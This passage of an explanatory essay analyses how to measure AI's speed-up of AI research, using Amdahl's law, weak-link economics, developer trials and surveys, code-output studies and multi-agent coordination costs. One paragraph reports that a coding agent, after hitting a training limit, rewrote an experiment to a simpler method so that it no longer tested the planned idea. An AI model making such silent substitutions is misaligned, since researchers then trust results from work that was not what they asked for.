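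Staff surveys also have problems. Anthropic used one in a February 2026 risk report. The evaluation group METR reviewed the report's section on AI research and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted from its own earlier research that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI does all of the research.

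### How an automation share misleads

Developers usually automate the easiest tasks first. Suppose a research group has 90 tasks that take one hour each and 10 that take 30 hours each (invented numbers). If AI takes over all the short tasks, it does 90 per cent of the tasks but only 90 of the 390 hours of work, or 23 per cent. Automating the last 10 tasks would then take far more work than automating the first 90. A steady rise in the share of tasks automated is therefore a poor basis for predicting when AI will do all of them.

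Models that grade themselves are another source of error. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude graded the sessions. A grader may miss the same errors as the model it grades and pass work that a specialist would reject. If a developer upgrades the grader between two measurements, the score can change even if the quality of the work does not.

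Anthropic tested for this bias in one case. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, asked several models what they would have done next, and had a Claude judge compare their answers with the researcher's choice. Its best model in April 2026 won 64 per cent of the comparisons. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20 per cent, so the judge evidently did not favour Claude every time. The win rate also depends heavily on the choice of cases, since the 64 per cent comes entirely from moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

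Comparisons are also unreliable when definitions differ between firms or years. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if nobody had to correct the agent, while OpenAI's successful tasks include many in which people intervened, so the two success rates would not be comparable even for identical work. The meaning of survey answers can also change when the questions stay the same, because researchers may stop reporting the time AI saves them on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

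Automation also creates new work, which can raise or lower AI's share of the total. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic cites them as work that would not otherwise have been done. Suppose a team of ten people does ten person-years of work in a year, and AI does only these fixes. Measured by the time people would need for each task, AI's share rises from zero to 4 out of 14 person-years, or 29 per cent, although the people are doing the same work as before.

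The same thing has probably happened to Anthropic's code on a large scale. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Seven-eighths of that code is therefore additional, so Claude's 80 per cent share cannot mean that it took over 80 per cent of what engineers used to write. Some of the extra code may be valuable, but much of it may be work that nobody thought worth doing by hand.

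People have to do some of the new work, such as checking the agents' code. If the researchers spent 20 hours on this in the 400-hour project, the agents would still have done 100 hours' worth of work but saved only 80 hours. Calculations of speed should use the hours saved. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company now has Claude check proposed changes as well, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

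Better data would help with several of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports. AI's share of advances would be harder to inflate with trivial tasks than its share of code. But someone would still have to decide how much credit to give an agent when a person chose the question and the agent found the answer.

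## From the share automated to a speed-up

If the automation share counts hours of human work, a short calculation turns it into a speed-up. Take a project that lasts a time T without AI. AI takes over tasks that used to fill a fraction f of that time and does them s times as fast, while people do everything else at their old pace. The human part still takes (1 − f)T, and AI's part takes fT/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

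speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run if only part of it can use extra processors. In the 40-week project, f was 0.35 for programming, so automating all the programming made the project only 1/0.65, or about 1.5, times as fast.

| f | Speed-up if s = 20 (invented) | Speed-up if AI's part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
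| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 16.8 | 100 |

When half the work is automated (f = 0.5), raising the speed-up on that half, s, from 20 to a million only lifts the overall speed-up from 1.9 to 2. Faster AI doesn't speed up the work that people still do, which is the human bottleneck. Even if Claude took no time over the 26 per cent of Anthropic's research that it led in August 2026, that alone would make research only about 1.35 times as fast.

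A present-day time log doesn't measure f, because f is a share of the hours people would have needed without AI. If AI has already taken over half the work and does it 20 times as fast, using its share of logged time as f would give a speed-up of 1.05, when the true figure is 1.9.

### Why most of the gain comes late

If f rises by 10 percentage points a year, from 0 to 1, while s stays at 20 (again, invented numbers), research is 1.9 times as fast after five years as at the start. The speed-up rises from 4.2 to 6.9 in the ninth year and from 6.9 to 20 in the tenth.

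If the project originally lasted 100 weeks, each year of automation removes 9.5 weeks. The first year's reduction makes little difference, but the tenth year's cuts the project from 14.5 weeks to 5. Research can therefore speed up modestly for years and then steeply, even when AI takes over tasks at a constant rate and no system makes a jump in capability.

This makes early evidence about takeoff hard to interpret. Amdahl's law predicts a small speed-up at f = 0.5 whether or not a steep gain comes later, so a small speed-up is only weak evidence against a fast takeoff. A sudden acceleration would not show that someone had built a new kind of system, because it could be the last stage of the piecemeal automation that Drexler described. But the steep gain comes only if f gets close to 1 while s stays high, and there are reasons to doubt both.

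### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that economic growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

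How much a weak link matters depends on whether other work can make up for it. A team that can run many experiments can test twenty mediocre ideas instead of thinking hard about one good one, so experiments can partly make up for a lack of good ideas. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. At σ = 0, tasks are strict complements, and extra experiments are worthless without more ideas to test. The higher σ is, the more easily extra output on one task makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 1 or above, unlimited output on a single task would make total output unlimited.

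The speed-up also depends on what people do after AI takes over their tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate the gain when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks made up a fraction f of costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − f)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). If the people who did those tasks all move to the remaining ones, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). For f = 0.9, the results are very different:

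| σ | Speed-up if nobody moves | Speed-up if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 37 | 370 |

Moving people multiplies the gain by ten in every row, because ten times as many people then work on the last tenth of the tasks. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation across the economy, includes the same two extremes as separate cases and lets people move freely by default.

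Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 10 here. The result is the same if tasks are strict complements and everyone whose work is automated moves to the remaining tasks, or if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and nobody moves. Amdahl's law is therefore a reasonable starting point, though the actual speed-up could be higher or lower. The largest speed-ups in the table are doubtful because they depend on programmers whose work AI has taken over being as good at choosing research problems as the people who already do it.

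The best evidence on σ in research is indirect. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median σ of about 0.5, but they are based on differences between the people in research teams, not between machines. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that much.

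Benjamin Jones also works out what a tenfold speed-up would take. He assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks and account for a third of spending, that σ is 0.5, and that the research budget can shift to wherever it helps most. However good AI is, it must then take over about half of the tasks that people still do before a tenfold speed-up is possible. If it takes over 60 per cent, machines must become about 100 times as productive. At 80 per cent, a tenfold improvement is enough. Under Amdahl's law, AI would have to take over at least 90 per cent.

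*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. But an optimist can accept everything in Benjamin Jones's example of a computer that inverts matrices. The computer removes one weak link and leaves the others, so its history is evidence that σ is low, but it doesn't show how far f will rise when a single technology can write code, read papers and propose hypotheses.

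### When people do the remaining tasks better

These calculations assume that an hour of human work is as good after automation as before. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) drop that assumption in *O-Ring Automation*. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In O-ring production, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the whole product. When machines take over some tasks, people can spend more time on the others and do them better.

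For example, suppose a project succeeds only if five tasks all go right, and each goes right 90 per cent of the time (these numbers are invented). The project then succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If AI takes over three tasks and is as reliable as people were, and the extra time lets people get the other two right 96 per cent of the time, the success rate rises to 67 per cent. Amdahl's law does not account for this gain. But if AI gets its tasks right only 80 per cent of the time, the success rate falls to 47 per cent, even with people's improvement. The laboratory might then finish projects much faster but get fewer good results per project.

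Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even if AI improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result by looking at the order of tasks in a workflow, where automating one step is more worthwhile if AI can also do the steps next to it. If briefing an AI system and checking its work takes two hours, handing over a single step that takes a person 90 minutes wastes half an hour. Handing over three such steps in a row, with one briefing and one check, saves two and a half hours. A small improvement that lets AI do the middle step could therefore lead a laboratory to hand over all three at once, and f would jump.

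### Which tasks stay human

Choosing problems is the task most often expected to stay with humans, along with research taste, the sense of which ideas and results are worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues name AI's lack of taste as one reason it might help with only part of the research process and leave people as the bottleneck. The human part of this work is probably shrinking. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with one worth testing, but it is part of what people mean by taste.

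Chan and colleagues expect that people could instead spend more of their time checking that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly. This checking has little effect on the speed-up when AI does a small share of the work, but becomes the main limit when AI does nearly all of it. Suppose checking a task done by AI takes people a tenth of the time the task originally took (an invented figure), and s is still 20. At f = 0.9, the speed-up falls from 6.9 to 4.3. At f = 0.99, it falls from 16.8 to 6.3, and checking takes up more than 60 per cent of the project's time.

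A laboratory could redesign verification by checking only a sample of results, or by writing automatic tests instead of reading code. Jones and Tonetti describe past automation similarly. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they first did it by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Verification could likewise remain necessary while people do less and less of it. How much less they can do depends on how well the laboratory's tests catch the mistakes that matter.

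Approval could stay human even if AI became good at it, because a company or government may want a particular person to answer for the decision. Approval takes few working hours, but it can take a lot of calendar time. If a decision needs ten minutes of thought but has to wait a week for a meeting, it adds a week to the project. That week is 1 per cent of a 100-week project and 20 per cent of a 5-week one.

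Even without such rules, the last human tasks could take a long time to disappear. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy in which machines learn tasks from data. They find that even where automation eventually becomes complete, the share of tasks that people do shrinks slowly in the long run, following a power law. To illustrate with invented numbers, the share might be 10 per cent after one year, 5 per cent after two and 1 per cent after ten. Amdahl's law would then cap the speed-up at 10, 20 and 100 times, so the cap would rise linearly rather than explosively.

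We may not be able to tell from past data which of these futures is coming. Jones and Tonetti simulate the US economy with complete automation, with 3 per cent of tasks never automated, and with a human share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it. When they base the simulation on the history of American business, growth is almost the same in all three cases for 75 years. After that it explodes in one case and falls to a low rate in another. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks still need people. These simulations cover a whole economy, with a σ of 0.3, and AI research could move much faster. But if the same holds in a laboratory, we could not tell from years of steady automation whether the last few per cent of tasks will be automated too.

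### How progress raises the share

Amdahl's law treats f and s as fixed, but better AI changes both. Economists who study this feedback have often reduced research to a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this assumption leads to an absurd conclusion, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The assumption also implies that many copies of a weak model can replace a strong one.

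Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research output AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. He holds the number of human researchers and the computing power for running AI fixed.

To see why the distinction matters, suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough computing power to run AI systems that do the work of another 900, and that its tasks are strict complements. The table gives the laboratory's research output in researcher-equivalents, before and after AI becomes twice as efficient.

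| Share of tasks AI can do | AI does the work of 900 | AI does the work of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1,900 |

When 50 per cent of tasks are automated, the 100 people concentrate on the remaining tasks and do them as fast as 200 people who had to do every task. Most of the AI systems have nothing useful to do, so making them more efficient does not help. At 99 per cent, people are no longer the constraint. The AI systems can still do only the work of 900 researchers, now spread over more tasks, so output rises further only if they become more efficient. In Amdahl's law, s (the speed-up on automated tasks) falls as f (the share automated) rises, unless AI becomes more efficient.

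Self-sustaining acceleration in this model therefore has two conditions, and each has to overcome the fact that ideas become harder to find. Every doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double AI's efficiency. It must also more than double the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on research, which for strict complements is the 1/(1 − f) of Amdahl's law. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must be above 1:

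- efficiency return = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort
- capability return = rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

In the model, research can accelerate without end even without full automation, if the human share shrinks fast enough. That share never reaches zero, much as in Drexler's "asymptotically recursive" process.

Tadepalli puts the efficiency return at 1.07. He estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold, so the condition only just holds. To estimate the capability return, he needs the rate at which the human share shrinks, which nobody has published. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 task categories but has released only the totals. He therefore uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter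 than its horizon and none that are longer. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60 per cent of the work left to people. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in horizons to better software and takes σ to be 0.61, which gives a capability return of 3.45.

Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations that vary the inputs over their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year, depending on what each study counts. The model leaves out experimental compute and any AI with better research taste than the best people.

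The capability estimate looks too high. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If each doubling cut the work left to people by 60 per cent, that work would shrink by about 92 per cent a year. Yet in August 2026 Anthropic rated none of its research as work Claude does without a person involved. Firms may keep people involved in tasks that AI could do alone, but a more likely reason is that a task's length is a poor guide to whether it will still need a person. For example, a good researcher may take twenty minutes to decide whether a surprising result is real, while a model that can complete a day-long software task may still get it wrong.

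## Checking the speed-up against measured output

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up that automating a given share of the work should produce. Checking whether researchers actually get that speed-up means following a chain of effects: AI makes a task faster, people then write more code, they finish more work, and AI itself improves faster. A gain at one step can shrink before the next, so a measured increase in code output may be larger than the resulting increase in AI progress.

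### Timing tasks with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points, so they must have believed it was cutting their time by about a fifth.

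The trial tested the tools of February to June 2025, and its result is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February 2026:

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
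| Late 2025, developers from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the follow-up does not show that AI made anyone faster. METR still thinks that it probably did and that the estimates are too low, because the study missed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

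Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the speed-up. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, seven of them take 9 hours each and three take 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 66, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. If the developer keeps the three easy tasks out of the trial, the total falls only from 70 hours to 63, and the measured speed-up is about 1.1 times.

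The follow-up had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

METR is therefore changing the study design. It could assign fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but those tasks may be less like their real work. It could also have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing, which would make them less selective about the tasks they submit, but even more people might refuse to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay might keep more people in the study.

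Such a trial goes out of date quickly because it takes months to run and the tools keep changing. Developers also need time to learn new tools, so a short trial may measure only the early part of the gain. And as AI gets better, it costs more to pay people to work without it.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are cheaper and give much higher estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It used three questions to measure how much AI increased the value of their work. One was how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3 times.

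Anthropic's own staff gave a higher figure. The company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of the model, gives a productivity gain of roughly four times. According to METR, this came from a Slack poll of 130 people. Cunningham and colleagues call it "very likely to be an overestimate", but use it as a generous assumption in a calculation about self-sustaining acceleration.

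It is also unclear what the staff meant by four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward reading, in which AI's help is worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour. That is a much stronger claim than saying some tasks now take a quarter of the time, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still spend half the day in meetings and reviews.

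Such answers are probably too high, for several reasons. People have to imagine how long their work would have taken without AI, and METR's first trial showed that they can badly misjudge this even for tasks they have just done. They may remember the tasks where AI helped most and forget the hours they spent correcting it. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

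METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. It could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have overcorrected.

The trend in the answers is more informative than their level. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. But respondents gave both answers in 2026, so the 2025 figure depends on their memory, and the rise could partly reflect a belief that AI must have become more useful.

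### Work that was not worth doing before

Even accurate answers about speed would overstate the gain in value, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and used to complete ten analyses at 4 hours each (again, invented numbers). AI cuts an analysis to 3 hours and lets her build an interactive chart of her data in 4 hours, which would have taken 40 by hand. She now does twelve analyses and one chart a week.

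Without AI, this week's work would have taken her 88 hours, so she can truthfully say that AI makes her 2.2 times as fast. But she is only 1.33 times as fast at the kind of analyses she did before AI. If the chart is worth as much to her project as two analyses, the value of her week's work has risen from ten analyses to fourteen, a factor of 1.4.

The figure of 2.2 counts the chart as 40 hours of work, although she would never have spent that long on it. The estimate that Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic would have taken an engineer four years has the same problem. METR thinks this substitution helps explain why its respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

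The gain on old tasks can also understate AI's value. If a new task leads to an important discovery, AI has been worth more than the time it saved on familiar work. A laboratory that wants to know how much faster its research is going therefore needs to estimate the value of the new work, which is harder than estimating how long it would have taken without AI. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge this better than the employees.

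### From more code to finished work

Company records don't rely on anyone's memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a software company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

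The average developer's output rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other changes at the company could have contributed to this, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46.

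Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods gave gains of only about 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods are too strict because they attribute the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI.

Developers produced only about 12 per cent more when they first adopted AI, but about twice as much after nine months. This may partly explain why short trials find such small gains. However, better models came out during the same months, and the researchers could not separate their effect from that of longer use.

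People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The records don't show how much the added code achieved.

He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the software industry because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on AI tools. It is less clearly an upper bound for AI developers, which have the same advantages and can use their best models before anyone else. AI developers may also gain more because they presumably have less old code. The company's gain was 44 per cent in newer code, compared with 12 per cent in code from before 2022, which could have been chance.

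Human review should have held the company back, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, but the company coped mostly by shifting review to automated tools. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

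The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that the code did not suddenly get worse. But slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, would not show up in that measure. In research, a mistake in an experiment's code can also produce a wrong conclusion without anything breaking.

There are signs of the same shift in code for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in public code from 224 organisations, the rate of human review is typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI than for others. The difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few people who submit a great deal of code.

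In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gain from writing code through the later stages of shipping it, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of automatic code completion and two kinds of coding agent.

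| Measure | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

AI therefore appears to have made these developers 17 times as productive if we count lines of code, but 1.3 times as productive if we count releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work needed at each stage. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, below the median of about 0.5 that Benjamin Jones cites for research teams. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, an elasticity of 0.25 would limit the speed-up to about 2.2 times if AI took over tasks that make up 90 per cent of costs and nobody moved to the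 remaining tasks. But the estimate of 0.25 comes from publishing software, and research may have different weak links.

These figures also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3 and another goes from 100 to 110 (invented numbers), the average gain is 105 per cent, but the two together produce only 12 per cent more. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers, so total output probably rose by less than the table suggests. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but had raised code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. Their estimate covers developers generally, not just those who had adopted agents.

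Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work too, because one release may contain much more than another. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had grown but their total use in the first three months had not. This gap matters less for AI research, because a laboratory doesn't need to find customers for a better training method and can use it as soon as its own researchers trust it.

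### From finished work to faster AI progress

Nobody has run a trial on the last link, which is the one that matters for takeoff. The available evidence is mostly developers' statements about their own models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model's AI research abilities were on the expected trendline and well below those of the company's human engineers. METR's outside testing was consistent with this.

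AI can be speeding up research even when progress stays on trend. For illustration, suppose capabilities have risen by 10 points a year, but would now rise by only 7 without AI because good ideas have become harder to find. If AI help keeps the rise at 10, research is about 1.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the graph is still a straight line. Conversely, a steeper line could come from larger training runs or more staff rather than from AI speeding up research.

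In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress attributable to AI. This is more relevant than a count of code because it concerns the pace of progress itself and tries to separate AI's contribution from other causes. It is evidence against the largest claims about how much AI already speeds up research. But attributing an acceleration to AI requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without it, and Anthropic is judging its own research.

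The company could also correctly report no doubling even if AI had made research 1.5 times as fast. The gains measured closest to finished work, about 1.5 times for pull requests and 1.3 times for releases, are both below the threshold of two. A recent speed-up might not qualify either, because it has to last to count as sustained, and better research takes time to appear in a finished model.

The result is consistent with the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff. If their work fills half of a project's time and the other half is waiting for computers, making them four times as fast makes the project only 1.6 times as fast. Their work would have to fill two-thirds of the time for a fourfold gain to double the project's pace.

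Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure how much researchers gain from a more capable model. A laboratory could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, so nobody would have to work without AI. The laboratory would still have to judge the teams by what they discovered, because those with the newer model would almost certainly write more code.

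## The cost of dividing research among many systems

Amdahl's law assumes that handing a task to an AI system adds no work elsewhere. In Drexler's account, a different system may do each task, so someone has to describe each piece of work, pass it on and fit the results together. This coordination overhead lowers the speed-up and affects whether separate services can compete with a single agent that completes a whole project.

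Suppose a developer wants to test a new way of choosing training data. In a pipeline of services, one system proposes the method, and others write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Each system has only the information that the others have written down for it. A single agent would have the reasons for all its earlier choices, at least while the record of its work fits in its context window (the amount of text a model can process at once).

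### Costs and gains of dividing a project

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built such a pipeline. Six AI agents handled the stages from finding an idea to outlining a paper, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments. They tried it on four machine-learning projects. Three failed, and the fourth led to a paper accepted by an experimental conference for AI-written research.

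The plan for one of the failed projects was to combine two existing methods. When the training run hit a limit after 1 per cent of its steps, the coding agent rewrote the program to use a simpler standard method, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. Coding agents also made up settings instead of looking them up in the plan. In the writing stage, the system relied on recent files and neglected the original idea, so the paper read like a list of experiments. Trehan and Chopra, who used models from 2025, did not try a single agent on the same projects, and one agent might have drifted just as badly over such long tasks.

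Vague instructions can lead agents to duplicate each other's work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends other agents to search the web. In one case, the lead's instructions were so short that one agent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Better instructions reduce the duplication, but the lead then has to decide how to divide the work before the other agents can start.

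As in O-ring production, one mistake in a pipeline can spoil the whole project. If each of six stages is done correctly 95 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the project is correct only 74 per cent of the time. A separate checker that catches and corrects half of the mistakes at each stage raises this to 86 per cent. A single agent can also check its own work, but it may repeat the reasoning that led to the mistake.

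How much a checker helps depends on what it can check against. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that training models on their own output works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but degrades elsewhere.

Dividing the work can also save time. At Anthropic, running several searches at once cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 per cent. Dividing the work also lets a developer use cheap models for part of it. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild programs that they could run but whose code they could not read. When a strong model led and cheap models helped with planning, the team got 47.5 per cent of the improvement of an all-strong team for 13.9 per cent of the extra cost. When the cheap models wrote the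 code instead, the team did worse than the strong model alone.

Samway and colleagues also found that adding more than four code writers brought no further benefit, because they spread the program over more files that the lead had to integrate. Teams did better than single agents overall, but they cost three to seven times as much, and most of them took longer to finish.

### Adding overhead to the formula

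Let h be the time that coordination adds, as a share of the project's original length. The formula becomes

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s + h)

With 80 per cent of the work automated (f = 0.8) and s = 20, the speed-up without overhead was about 4.2. If h is 0.1, it falls to 2.9 (these numbers are again invented). A project that used to take 100 weeks then takes 34, with 20 weeks of work by people, 4 by AI and 10 of coordination.

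Coordination overhead, like human checking, matters more as more of the work is automated. If AI did all the work (f = 1) at the same speed, an overhead of h = 0.1 would cut the speed-up from 20 to 6.7. However much the AI improved, the speed-up could not then exceed 10 unless coordination also got faster.

Whether coordination gets faster depends on who does it. If people write the instructions and merge the results, h stays roughly the same when models improve, and coordination becomes another human bottleneck. If AI systems do it, h can shrink as they get faster.

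This overhead is easy to count twice. If a developer times whole tasks, including briefing an agent and checking its work, the measured speed-up already includes part of h. A speed-up measured from company records of finished work includes nearly all of it. The overhead term belongs in calculations that start from an automation share and assume AI's part runs at full speed.

### More researchers or faster ones

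Researchers who never hand work to one another can still duplicate each other's discoveries, because people working at the same time tend to pursue the same promising ideas. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and describe it with an exponent, λ. Research output grows in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, so λ is the elasticity of output with respect to that number.

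If λ were 1, a thousand times as many researchers would produce a thousand times as much research. At λ = 0.7 they would produce about 126 times as much, and at λ = 0.4 about 16 times as much.

This penalty comes from adding researchers, not from making them faster. A researcher who works a thousand times as fast can finish each study before choosing the next, which avoids duplicate work. The table compares three ways to do a thousand times as much research in a year.

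| Workforce | Output at λ = 0.4 | Output at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as many researchers, at the old speed | 16 times | 126 times |
| 10 times as many, each 100 times as fast | 251 times | 501 times |
| The same number, each 1,000 times as fast | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

Counting a million copies of a model as a million extra researchers may therefore be far too optimistic, while applying λ to the copies' speed as well may be too pessimistic. The bottom row assumes that experiments can keep up with the researchers and that a researcher with more time keeps making progress.

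Current agents often gain little from working longer. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that giving an agent 12 hours instead of 6 on a machine-learning problem raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100. Two agents that shared their findings for 6 hours, at the same cost, scored 5.4 points more than a single agent. If an agent runs out of ideas after six hours, making it faster will mostly bring it to that point sooner.

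*AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a system of AI research agents, estimates that the best number of agents grows with the square root of the computing budget. With 100 times the budget, a developer should run 10 times as many agents for 10 times as long. This result applies only to that system, whose agents explore separately and never wait for one another.

### Single agents and teams on the same budget

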